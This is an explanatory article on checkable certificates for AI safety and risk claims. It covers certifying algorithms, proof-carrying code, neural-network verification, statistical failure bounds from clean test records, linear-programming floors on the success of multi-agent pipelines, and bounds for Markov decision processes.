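# Checkable certificates for AI risk and safety bounds

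## What a checkable certificate is and what it asks the reader to trust

A checkable certificate is data that accompanies a claim and lets someone else confirm the claim with a simple check, without trusting the person or software that produced it. Computer scientists developed the idea to catch bugs in complicated algorithms and to run untrusted code safely, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence. A developer may claim that an AI system fails in at most one case in a thousand, or that a neural network in an aircraft never gives a particular piece of bad advice. Outsiders usually have little evidence beyond the developer's own tests. A certificate lets them check such a claim themselves, but they still have to trust the checking procedure and accept that the claim as written captures what they care about.

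### Finding an answer and checking one

The number 8051 is not prime. Someone who doesn't know its factors might try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would fail with 22 primes before reaching 83. Someone who has the factors can confirm that 8051 is not prime with one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8051. This check works whether the factors came from trial division, from noticing that 8051 is 90² − 7², or from a lucky guess by an unreliable program.

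Here "8051 is composite" is the claim and the pair (83, 97) is the certificate. The prover is the person or program that produces both, and nobody needs to trust it. The checker is the person or program that tests the certificate, and it must be correct. A checker is sound if it never accepts a certificate for a false claim. A checker that only multiplies the two numbers is not sound, because it would accept (1, 8053) as evidence that 8053 is composite, although 8053 is prime. The checker must also confirm that both factors exceed 1.

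That requirement comes from the specification, which precisely defines what the claim means. Here, the specification is the definition of a composite number. For an AI system, it defines what counts as safe or as a failure. The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted certificate to establish the claim. For 8051, it consists of the definition, the multiplication routine and the reader's own copy of the number. The reader learns much less from a rejected certificate than from an accepted one. For example, 81 × 99 fails the check because the product is 8019, but 8051 is still composite.

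### Certifying algorithms

The general idea comes from work on software libraries. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an answer y, and the user cannot tell whether a bug has made y wrong. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that also returns a witness w. A separate checker accepts the triple (x, y, w) only if w proves that y is correct for x.

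Suppose a program outputs 97 as the greatest common divisor of 8051 and 8633. Two divisions confirm that 97 divides both numbers, but they don't rule out a larger common divisor. The extended version of Euclid's algorithm certifies that none exists by supplying two small integers, −15 and 14, for which 14 × 8633 − 15 × 8051 = 97. Any number that divides both 8051 and 8633 must also divide the left-hand side of this equation, so it must divide 97 and cannot be larger than 97.

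The practical motivation for certificates came from a bug in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. In 1991 LEDA gained a test for whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent LEDA's makers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a planar drawing of a graph that the program had classed as non-planar. They took some days to find the mistake. The algorithm was correct and well known, but the implementation contained an error. The program already gave evidence when it answered "planar", but none when it answered "non-planar". The repaired version points to a small forbidden pattern inside every non-planar graph. The user can see from the pattern that no planar drawing exists, without knowing the harder theorem that every non-planar graph contains such a pattern.

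Checkers of this kind tend to be much shorter than the programs whose output they check. McConnell and colleagues count 280 lines in LEDA for finding a maximum matching (the largest set of edges in a graph no two of which share an endpoint) and 26 for checking one. For planarity, they count 900 and 130. The idea is still in use. In *Certifying Software Verification*, Beyer (2025) presented it to a seminar on certifying algorithms as a model for tools that verify software.

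A checker may also use randomness. Suppose someone claims that AB = C for n × n matrices A, B and C. Recomputing the product is slow, but in 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster check, which multiplies both sides by a random vector of zeros and ones and compares the results in about n² steps. If C is wrong, one such vector exposes the error with probability at least one half, and twenty independent vectors all miss it with probability less than one in a million. Soundness then holds up to a stated probability of error, which most users would accept.

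An accepted witness shows only that the program worked on one input, so each new input needs its own witness. The checker must also use the original input, not a copy that the program could have altered. McConnell and colleagues warn that when checking a sorting program, confirming that the output list is in order proves little unless the checker also confirms that it holds the same items as the input.

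### Proof-carrying code

Safety claims usually concern every future run of a system, and proof-carrying code is a closer precedent for certifying such claims. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) asked how an operating system can safely run a program from an untrusted source inside its own protected memory. Their test case was the packet filter, a small program that selects which network messages an application receives.

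The operating system's designer first publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which memory addresses foreign code may read and write. A fixed procedure turns any program into a logical formula that, if true, implies the program obeys the policy. The programmer proves the formula and ships the proof with the code. The host derives the formula again from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it. If an attacker has altered the code, the formula changes and the old proof fails the check, unless it also proves the new formula. In that case the altered code still obeys the policy.

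Checking took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was done only once, after which the filters ran at full speed without further safeguards. Producing the proofs was the hard part, and Necula and Lee call automating it one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. That work falls, appropriately, on the party that wants its code accepted. According to Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, the host has to trust two things: the short algorithm that validates proofs, whose core fits in a couple of pages of code, and the soundness of its own safety policy.

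### Why the absence of a violation is hard to certify

A claim about all of a neural network's inputs can be easier to refute than to prove. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example using ReLU networks, whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. One small network computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). A second has the same shape but less tidy weights. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), which fits the conjecture that its output is always within 0.1 of the larger input. The pair (4, 93) refutes this, since the output is 92.79, and anyone can confirm the refutation by running the network once. Had the conjecture been true, no number of runs would have proved it, because infinitely many pairs would remain untested.

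A proof has to cover all inputs, and for a ReLU network it can do this by checking a finite number of cases. Each unit is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, so the search for a violation becomes a linear program. This is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, which computers solve efficiently. For example, suppose the claim is that the output of the first of Bollig's networks never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If x₁ is at least x₂, the output is x₁, and otherwise it is x₂. Neither exceeds 1, so these two cases prove the claim. But a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which for 300 units is more than 10⁹⁰.

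Complexity theory makes the asymmetry precise. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate whose length and checking time grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem, and to coNP if every "no" has one. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for any of them would yield a fast method for all. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an allowed input that breaks a given rule is NP-complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original argument for this. That argument used the violating input as the certificate without showing that it could be written briefly, and a real number may need infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of on and off units. Once the pattern is fixed, finding a violating input is a linear program, and if a linear program has a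 solution, it has one of polynomial size. Therefore, if any input breaks the rule, there is one that can be written briefly.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that if every network that has no violation had a polynomial-size proof of safety, NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. Keeping the architecture simple does not help much. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is hard even when the safety claim is only that one output stays below a fixed threshold, for any region of inputs that has some volume.

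These limits apply to the worst case. If NP and coNP differ, no scheme gives short certificates to all safe networks, but a particular network may have a very short one, as Bollig's does. Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem can be solved efficiently when the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound. Long certificates can still be worth having. McConnell and colleagues considered restricting their definition to short, quickly checked witnesses but decided against it, because that would confine certification to problems in both NP and coNP, and programmers had already certified useful answers outside that range. Isac and colleagues took the same view when they added proof production to Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks. The theorems also don't prevent a developer who is free to choose a network's design from picking one that is easy to certify.

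### Who checks the checker

In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) list four sources of error in verification software: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms or shortcuts, rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on limited-precision numbers), and faults in third-party components. With a certificate, the reader doesn't have to trust that the software avoided these errors, provided that the checker is sound.

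The strongest assurance about a checker comes from a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Isabelle in which a small program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of the logic, no matter how the proof was written. Chatterjee and colleagues used Isabelle to prove their certificates sound and to generate a checker that is itself proved correct. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes similar work on checkers from LEDA. The same method can shrink a trusted base further. Early proof-carrying code included the typing rules of a programming language in its logic, so a mistake in those rules could have let unsafe code through. Appel and Felty proved such rules as lemmas from more basic logic, so the host no longer had to trust them.

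No proof assistant can confirm that the specification is the right one. Bollig observes that nobody can write down mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore prove properties they can write down. The most common is robustness, which means that for every input within a distance ε of a given input, the output stays within δ of the original output. A useless network can still have a certificate of robustness. For example, a network that labels every picture a cat is completely robust because its output never changes.

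The network covered by a proof can also differ from the network in use, and the proof applies to the deployed network only to the extent that the two agree. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that verifiers work on a translation of the network into a standard exchange format, and that proofs often treat its numbers as exact reals while the deployed program rounds them. The format has no formal definition of its operations. For convolution, a basic operation in image networks, Cordeiro and colleagues found one descriptive sentence in the format's documentation and no mathematics.

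### Proofs, repeated runs and guarantees of execution

A mathematical proof covers every case in its statement, including those nobody has run, and a sceptic can check it without access to the prover's machines. Developers also publish weaker evidence that outsiders can check, and it is easy to overestimate how much that evidence proves.

Suppose a developer reports that a model answered 912 of 1,000 test questions correctly. This claim involves no theorem. If the developer releases the model, the questions and the scoring program, others can repeat the computation and see whether they also get 912. Agreement shows that the developer did not invent the number, but the scoring program could still be wrong, since everyone who runs the same faulty script will get the same wrong figure. Repeating the computation also takes about as much work as the original run, so it lacks the main attraction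 of a certificate, which is that it is easy to check. It also requires access that many companies refuse to give.

If the model has to stay secret, cryptography or hardware can replace repeating the test. A zero-knowledge proof confirms a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else about the data. An attestation is a signed statement by a secure processor of which program and data it ran. Either can show that a particular program, given a particular model, output 912. Someone who accepts the zero-knowledge proof trusts the assumptions behind its cryptography, and someone who accepts the attestation trusts the chip and its manufacturer. Neither method checks the quality of the test, so a verified high score could still come from questions that were too easy.

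### What a clean test record proves

Most evidence about how often AI systems fail comes from trials, and here a theorem and a record of runs work together. Suppose a system fails with an unknown probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

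p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding when to deploy AI systems, calculates that 29 trials without a failure bound the failure rate below 0.10, 299 below 0.01, and 2,995 below 0.001. If the true rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. The bound is close to 3/n for n trials, so making it ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, and a bound of one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Because the target determines how many trials are needed, Srivastava wants developers to decide before testing begins on the highest failure rate they can tolerate.

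The formula is a special case of a method that the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. With k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for a bound of 0.01 from 299 to 473. The two-sided version allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so after 60 trials without a failure it gives an upper bound of 0.060, compared with 0.049 from the one-sided formula.

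The 95% confidence level describes the procedure, not any one system. Among many developers who use the procedure honestly, at most about one in twenty will publish a bound below the true failure rate. A developer who tests twenty versions of a system and reports only the one with the fewest failures loses this protection, even though every number in the report is true. The trials must also be independent, since 299 rewordings of one question may amount to little more than one trial, and the test cases must resemble those the system will receive in use. The bound doesn't indicate how soon an attacker will find a failure, because an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures instead of drawing inputs at random.

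Readers can ask the same five questions about any of these kinds of evidence: what it proves, what object it covers, what inputs it uses, who can check it and with how much work, and what it assumes. If a system completes 299 trials without a failure, the result is a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. The object is the exact configuration the developer tested, including its model, prompts, tools and permissions, and the evidence may no longer apply if any of these change. The inputs are the 299 cases and a verdict on each. Anyone can check the formula with a calculator, but someone who doubts the count needs access to the system to rerun the trials. The result assumes that the trials were independent and typical of real use, that the verdicts were correct, and that nobody left out a bad run.

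## A failure bound for a chain of AI agents, certified by linear programming

Developers often build AI products as chains of agents, language models that each carry out one stage of a task and pass the result to the next. One agent might work out a refund, a second might check it against company policy, and a third might write to the customer. The task succeeds only if every stage does. A developer who has run the whole chain on many tasks can count the failures and use the count to bound the chain's failure rate. Often the developer has less evidence, and may know how often each stage succeeds and how often some pairs of stages succeed on the same task, but have no record of all the stages running together.

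*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows how to use a linear program to turn such partial records into a floor on the chance of complete success, which holds if the records are right. Every linear program with an optimal answer has a certificate for that answer, which a reader can check by hand if the chain is short.

### Why single-stage success rates are not enough

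The common shortcut for estimating how often all the stages in a chain succeed is to multiply their individual success rates. For three stages that each succeed on 60% of tasks, this gives 0.6³, or 21.6%. The result is correct if the stages succeed or fail independently. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, people routinely state this assumption but rarely test it.

Even if tests show that every pair of stages is independent, multiplying the stages' success rates can give the wrong rate for the whole chain. Suppose that stages 1 and 2 each succeed on half of all tasks, independently, and that stage 3 succeeds exactly when one of them succeeds and the other fails. Each stage then succeeds on half of the tasks, and both stages in any pair succeed on a quarter, as they would if all three were independent. Multiplying the three rates gives a 12.5% chance that all three succeed, but the true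 figure is zero because stage 3 fails whenever stages 1 and 2 both succeed.

In 1951 Maurice Fréchet published bounds that need no assumption about dependence. The chance that at least one stage fails is at most the sum of the stages' failure rates. For success rates p₁, …, pₘ this means

P(all succeed) ≥ p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. In the other direction, complete success cannot be more likely than success at the least reliable stage. Both limits are sharp, since for any success rates some form of dependence reaches them. Four stages that are each 99% reliable have a floor of 96%, which is useful. Four stages at 75% have a floor of exactly zero, and so do three stages at 60%.

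### A floor that a reader can check in eight cases

Joint measurements can raise the floor. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, each of three stages succeeds with probability 0.6 and each pair succeeds together with probability 0.465237. Let h₁ equal 1 on tasks where stage 1 succeeds and 0 where it fails, and define h₂ and h₃ in the same way. The product h₁h₂h₃ is then 1 only when all three stages succeed. Now give a weight of +1 to the pair of stages 1 and 2, +1 to the pair of stages 1 and 3, and −1 to stage 1. On every task,

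h₁h₂ + h₁h₃ − h₁ ≤ h₁h₂h₃.

Three stages can succeed or fail in only eight patterns, and the inequality holds in each of them:

| h₁ h₂ h₃ | h₁h₂ + h₁h₃ − h₁ | h₁h₂h₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 |

An inequality that holds on every task also holds for averages over tasks. The average of h₁h₂ is the rate at which stages 1 and 2 succeed together, and the average of each other term is likewise the success rate for the stages in it. The chance that all three stages succeed is therefore at least 0.465237 + 0.465237 − 0.6, or about 0.3305. The three weights, known as dual multipliers, are the certificate.

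No other choice of weights could extract a higher floor from the same rates, because the following distribution matches all of them, up to rounding, and succeeds completely with probability 0.3305:

| Stages that succeed | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.330475 |
| 1 and 2 only | 0.134763 |
| 1 and 3 only | 0.134763 |
| 2 and 3 only | 0.134763 |
| none | 0.265237 |

Stage 1 succeeds in the first three rows, which add up to 0.6, and stages 1 and 2 both succeed in the first two, which add up to 0.4652. The weights work so well because the two sides of the inequality differ only when stage 1 succeeds alone, which never happens in this distribution.

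Single-stage rates alone gave a floor of 0. A popular alternative is to fit a statistical model of the dependence between stages. The standard choice in reliability engineering is the Gaussian copula, which treats each stage's success as depending partly on a hidden, normally distributed factor that all stages share, such as task difficulty. Fitted to the rates above, it gives 0.392. That is higher than 0.3305, but it is correct only if the model is. The floor, the five-pattern distribution and the copula's figure all come from Bhardwaj and colleagues, who give the floor as 2q − p, where q is the pair rate and p the single-stage rate. The multipliers are worked out here from that formula.

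### Duality and the Farkas lemma

The same method works for m stages and any set of measured joint rates. The unknowns are the probabilities of the 2ᵐ patterns of success and failure, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Each measured rate is the sum of the probabilities of the patterns in which the measured stages all succeed. Minimising the probability of the all-success pattern under these constraints is a linear program. George Boole wrote about bounding one probability using others in 1854, and Theodore Hailperin treated Boole's problem as a linear program in 1965. The only novelty Bhardwaj and colleagues claim is using the linear program to certify agent pipelines, with measurement error included.

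A certificate assigns a multiplier to each measured group of stages, and one more, y₀, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. To test it, the reader adds y₀, for each pattern, to the multipliers of all the groups that succeed in that pattern. The total must be at most 1 for the all-success pattern and at most 0 for every other pattern. The reader then multiplies each inequality by the unknown probability of its pattern and adds up the results. This shows that y₀ plus the sum of each multiplier times its group's measured success rate is at most the chance of complete success.

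This argument, called weak duality, shows that any multipliers that pass the test give a valid floor. Strong duality, which is harder to prove, adds that the best multipliers reach the minimum exactly, so a solver that has found the sharpest floor can always supply a certificate for it. Fréchet's floor for three stages also has such a certificate, with a multiplier of 1 on each stage and y₀ = −2.

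Duality works for linear constraints in general. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2017) gives a small example. If 5x − y ≥ 2 and 3x − 2y ≤ 1, subtracting the second constraint from the first gives 2x + y ≥ 1. The multipliers 1 and −1 certify this bound.

If a set of linear constraints has no solution, then by the Farkas lemma some weighted combination of them is an evident contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. The list of weights is called a Farkas vector. For example, if we add to the three-stage example the constraint that complete success has probability at most 0.33, no distribution satisfies the enlarged system, and the same three multipliers reduce it to 0.3305 ≤ 0.33. Farkas vectors can also show that reported data are impossible. If a developer reports that stage 1 succeeds on 60% of tasks and that stages 1 and 2 both succeed on 65%, the constraints combine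 into 0.65 ≤ 0.60.

Engineers have extended the approach beyond plain success and failure. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) defines the best upper bound on a system's chance of failure as the highest chance that any scenario consistent with the available information allows. Its simplest example is Markov's inequality. If a damage score Y lies between 0 and 1 and has mean m, the chance that Y reaches a threshold a is at most m/a. For a mean of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.5, that is 4%. The bound holds because the quantity that is 1 when Y reaches a and 0 otherwise never exceeds Y/a, so its mean is at most m/a. The chance equals m/a when Y takes only the values 0 and a, so the bound can't be tightened.

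Owhadi and colleagues also prove that a search over infinitely many distributions often reduces to a small one. They study a steel ball fired at a steel plate whose thickness, angle and impact speed are uncertain. To find the worst case, they need to consider only distributions in which each quantity takes at most two values. However, they assume the three quantities are independent. Independence is not a linear constraint, so a list of multipliers may no longer be enough to certify the sharpest bound.

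### Measurement errors and rounding errors

A developer can only estimate the true rates from a finite number of test runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore replace each rate with a Clopper–Pearson interval and let the rates in the linear program take any values inside their intervals. The certificate stays almost the same, but the reader now uses the lower end of the interval wherever a multiplier is positive and the upper end wherever it is negative, which gives the lowest floor the intervals allow. If the intervals put each pair rate between 0.44 and 0.49 and each single-stage rate between 0.57 and 0.63, the floor in the example becomes 0.44 + 0.44 − 0.63 = 0.25.

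The floor is safe only if every interval contains its true rate. For a 95% guarantee with ten measured rates, each interval may have at most a 0.5% chance of missing its rate, so that the ten chances add up to no more than 5%. Since the guarantee covers all the intervals together, the developer can choose the multipliers after seeing the data. But each additional rate widens every interval, so an extra measurement could in principle lower the floor. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that a developer can prevent this by fixing in advance the largest set of rates that might be used and sizing every interval for that set. In one of their data sets, this precaution lowered a floor from 0.2455 to 0.2357.

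Rounding errors in the solver are easier to deal with. Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so the multipliers they return may slightly violate some of the inequalities. If the left-hand side exceeds the right-hand side by at most d in every pattern, the average excess is also at most d, because the probabilities of the patterns add up to 1. The reader can then subtract d from the floor to get a valid bound. If a solver had returned 1.000001, 1.000001 and −0.999999 in the three-stage example, the largest excess would have been 0.000003, in the all-success pattern. The checker has to compute d exactly, but the reader does not have to trust the solver's arithmetic.

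### Why long chains are harder to check

Each extra stage doubles the number of patterns, so twenty stages have about a million and fifty have about 10¹⁵. A certificate with a multiplier for every stage and every pair would need only 1,276 numbers for fifty stages, including y₀, but checking it against every pattern would be infeasible. Bhardwaj and colleagues solve their programs for up to four stages in milliseconds and describe a fifty-stage pipeline as out of reach. They suggest certifying parts of a long chain and combining the results, but it is unknown how much this would loosen the bound.

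In *Extremal Probability Bounds in Combinatorial Optimization*, Padmanabhan, Ahipasaoglu and colleagues (2021) study problems where only the rates of single components are known. The dual program again has few multipliers but a number of inequalities that grows exponentially. They found that whether a shortcut exists depends on the question. Given a list of groups of components, a linear program of manageable size can compute the highest possible chance that at least one group contains r or more working components, but computing the lowest possible chance is NP-hard.

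For some multipliers, a short argument covers every pattern at once. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) uses such a bound. The stages are points joined by links into a tree, a connected diagram without loops. The sum of the individual stages' failure rates, minus the joint failure rate of each linked pair, is an upper bound on the chance that at least one stage fails. If k stages fail on some task, at most k − 1 links can join two failed stages, since one more would close a loop. So the number of failures minus the number of such links is at least 1 whenever any stage fails, however many stages there are.

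The three-stage certificate is an instance of this bound, with stage 1 linked to stages 2 and 3. Each stage fails with probability 0.4 and each pair fails together with probability 0.2652, so the chance of any failure is at most 1.2 − 2 × 0.2652 = 0.6695. This is equivalent to the floor of 0.3305 on the chance that no stage fails. Li warns against subtracting the overlap of every pair. In this example, that would give 1.2 − 3 × 0.2652 = 0.4043, which is too low because the chain fails with probability 0.6695 under the five-pattern distribution.

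Li tried the method only on two-stage pipelines, in which language models classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. The certificate built from separate stage records and pair overlaps gave a bound that was on average 0.6% tighter than the sum of the failure rates. The gain was small because failures at the two stages overlapped only moderately, and because proving any overlap required a large test sample.

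### How often agents fail together

The overlap can be much larger when agents share a model. In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues, who are independent researchers, reported an experiment on this with 18,000 missions, each a small retail or financial task such as applying a refund policy or screening a name against a watchlist. One agent handed its work to a second, and ordinary code rather than a model checked whether each agent had met its requirements. The first agent always ran mistral-small-24b. The second ran the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor in another 6,000, and a model from a different vendor in the remaining 6,000.

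When both agents ran the same model, at least one failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of these (90.0%). The first agent failed on 39.4% of all missions and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent.

Whether this overlap helps depends on how the agents are combined. In a chain it helps, because failures on the same tasks leave more tasks on which both agents succeed. Both agents succeeded on 60% of missions, whereas multiplying their success rates gives 38%. The overlap is harmful when the second agent is a safeguard, such as a reviewer or a backup, because joint failures then need to be rare. Multiplying the failure rates would have understated the rate of joint failures by more than half.

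A handoff can cause some shared failures by itself, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But when agents worked side by side without seeing one another's output, two agents with the same model still failed together on 83% to 85% of the missions on which either failed. Substituting a different model weakened the association in all three arrangements that the researchers tried. Whether the different models came from the same vendor made no consistent difference. The substitutes also differed from the original in ability, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of having similar ability. None of the three models is a frontier system.

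The data for the floor come from another run, in which four agents with the same model worked side by side on 717 missions. All four succeeded on 53.3% of them. The linear program certified a floor of 0.2455 from the four single rates and six pair rates. Adding the four triple rates raised it to 0.4116. Most of the remaining gap to 53.3% is due to the limited number of missions. If the measured rates were exact, the first ten would put the chance of all four succeeding between 0.508 and 0.557, and all fourteen would put it between 0.527 and 0.534.

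The run shows how much triple rates can add, but a developer with these data would not need the linear program. All four agents worked on the same missions, so the developer could count the 382 complete successes directly and get a floor of about 0.50. The method is useful when that count does not exist, for instance because different teams tested overlapping parts of a chain and nobody ran the whole chain.

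### Why more data can make a fitted model worse

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that nobody should certify the copula's figure of 0.392, which is higher than the floor of 0.3305. The copula and the five-pattern distribution have exactly the same single and pair rates, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. If the five-pattern distribution is the true one, the fitted copula overstates the chance of success by 0.062. A confidence bound based on the copula lies below 0.392 by a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of missions n grows, but the error stays at 0.062. With enough missions, the supposed lower bound therefore almost always exceeds the true chance of success.

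They tested this on simulated missions drawn from the five-pattern distribution, with 200 repetitions at each sample size. A bound that should have been correct 95% of the time was correct in 72 of 200 repetitions with 250 missions, 14 with 500, 6 with 1,000 and 2 with 2,000. When they drew the missions from the copula itself, the same bound was correct 94% to 96% of the time. The linear-programming floor was correct in every repetition of both simulations.

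The five-pattern distribution is a worst case by construction, and nothing suggests that real agents behave like it. In the run with four agents, the observed rate of complete success was near the middle of the range that the pair rates allowed, so a fitted model may be close to the truth. But single and pair rates are not enough to tell whether it is, so a sceptic has no reason to accept the extra six percentage points. Measuring triple rates would help settle this.

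### Certificates for whole-number problems

A solver can help with chains that are too long to check pattern by pattern. Finding the pattern that violates a proposed inequality by the most is an integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Each product such as h₁h₂ becomes an extra variable with a few linear constraints. But a reader who relies on the solver's answer that no pattern violates the inequality has to trust the solver again, and integer-programming solvers occasionally return wrong results. Cheung and colleagues devised a certificate format for such answers and named it VIPR after the title of their paper.

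Farkas vectors are not enough for these problems. Cheung and colleagues give the example

2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1,  3x₁ − 4x₂ ≤ 2,  −x₁ + 6x₂ ≤ 3.

These constraints have a solution in fractions, x₁ = 10/17 and x₂ = −1/17, so no weighted combination of them is a contradiction. But they have no solution in whole numbers. A whole number x₁ is either at most 0 or at least 1. If x₁ ≤ 0, the first constraint gives x₂ ≥ 1/3 and the third gives x₂ ≤ 1/2, and no whole number lies between these limits. If x₁ ≥ 1, the second constraint gives x₂ ≥ 1/4, so the whole number x₂ is at least 1. But adding one third of the second constraint to the third gives x₂ ≤ 11/14.

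This proof uses all three kinds of inference in a VIPR certificate:

- **Linear combination** adds constraints together with suitable weights, as in a Farkas vector.
- **Rounding** tightens a limit on a quantity that must be whole, for example from x₂ ≥ 1/4 to x₂ ≥ 1.
- **Case splitting** assumes first one and then the other of two alternatives that cover every whole number, and drops the assumptions once both have led to the same conclusion.

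A certificate lists these steps in order, and the checker tests them one by one.

Cheung and colleagues added certificates to an exact version of SCIP, an academic solver. This version combines fast floating-point arithmetic with exact fractions so that rounding cannot affect its answers. On 39 of the easier problems in their test set, solving took 23 seconds on average, or 48 seconds when the solver also wrote a certificate, and checking the certificate took 12 seconds. For 17 of 107 problems, the certificate file reached a limit of 10 gigabytes before the solver had finished. Much of that was redundant, and in one case a clean-up program cut the file to 8 kilobytes.

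Eifler and Gleixner (2023) later added cutting planes to the exact solver and showed how to justify each one with VIPR's rules, in *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework*. Cutting planes are extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions but keep all whole-number ones. With them, the solver solved 21.5% more problems from a standard benchmark.

The original VIPR checker can accept a false certificate. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (Wood, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for the problem of maximizing x₁ + x₂ when each variable is 0 or 1. The maximum is 2, but the forged certificate gives it as 1. It lists the solution (0, 1), whose total is 1, and uses that solution as proof that no total can exceed 1. The solution only shows that the maximum is at least 1, so the checker accepted an inequality that pointed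 the wrong way. Wood and colleagues consider it unlikely that an established solver would produce such a file, but a dishonest prover might, so a sound checker has to reject it.

To fix this, they stated precisely what makes a VIPR certificate valid. They translate each certificate into a logical formula without variables, which a standard solver can evaluate as true or false. Using Why3, a platform for machine-checked proofs, they proved that the formula is true exactly when the certificate is valid. The proof covers the translation as a mathematical rule, but not the C++ program of about 4,500 lines that carries it out or the solver that evaluates the formula, so both must still be trusted.

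### What the multipliers cannot confirm

Checking the multipliers confirms only that the floor follows from the measured rates. The rates rest on the same assumptions as a clean test record, including that the trials are independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for correlation between successive missions and found little. When they assumed more correlation than they had found, by counting every 1,500 missions as 1,000, the floors fell by at most 2.7 percentage points.

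The missions came from six task generators in two fields, and all ran within about four hours on one day. A floor computed from them is not guaranteed to hold for other work, such as writing software or answering medical questions.

The same researchers wrote the agents' requirements and the code that labeled each result a success or failure, and the lead author is affiliated with Qualixar, which develops the software under evaluation. An earlier version of that software stored results in two formats, so one requirement worked correctly when the software enforced it but silently came out as false when the software measured compliance. That requirement therefore had two different compliance rates, and multipliers applied to the wrong one would still have passed every test. The researchers have published their code but release the records of individual missions only on request, so an outsider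 who wants to recount the failures must ask for the records or pay to run the missions again.

Finally, if a vendor updates the model behind one agent, the old rates may no longer hold, but the multipliers will still pass the check.

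## A bound on the chance of reaching a bad state in a decision model

The linear program for agent chains treats each task as a single pattern of successes and failures. Many systems instead act repeatedly, and each action changes the situation they face next. A warehouse robot picks a route, meets an obstacle and picks again, and a software agent may retry a failed step many times. The main risk is often that such a system ever reaches a bad state, such as a collision or a deleted database. A developer with a mathematical model of the system can bound the chance of this with a certificate that contains one number for each state.

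### Markov decision processes

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the possible next states, which depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each policy has some chance of eventually reaching a bad state, and the goal is to bound the highest of these chances. This bound covers every policy, including one that an adversary picks or one that a neural network has learned and nobody understands.

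Consider a system that starts in state s0. It moves to s1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a safe state, where it stays. Two actions are available in s1. The first reaches the bad state with probability 0.2 and otherwise leads to the safe state. The second reaches the bad state with probability 0.05 and otherwise returns to s0, so the system may reach s1 again. The riskiest policy takes the first action and reaches the bad state with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A policy that always takes the second action has a risk of about 0.0055, including the risk from repeated visits to s1.

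### One number per state

The certificate gives each state a number x(s) between 0 and 1, which claims to be an upper bound on the risk from that state. The bad state gets 1 and the safe state gets 0. To check the numbers, the reader performs one Bellman step, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For each action, the reader averages the numbers of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and then takes the highest average over the actions. The certificate passes if this result never exceeds the state's own number:

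x(s) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′),

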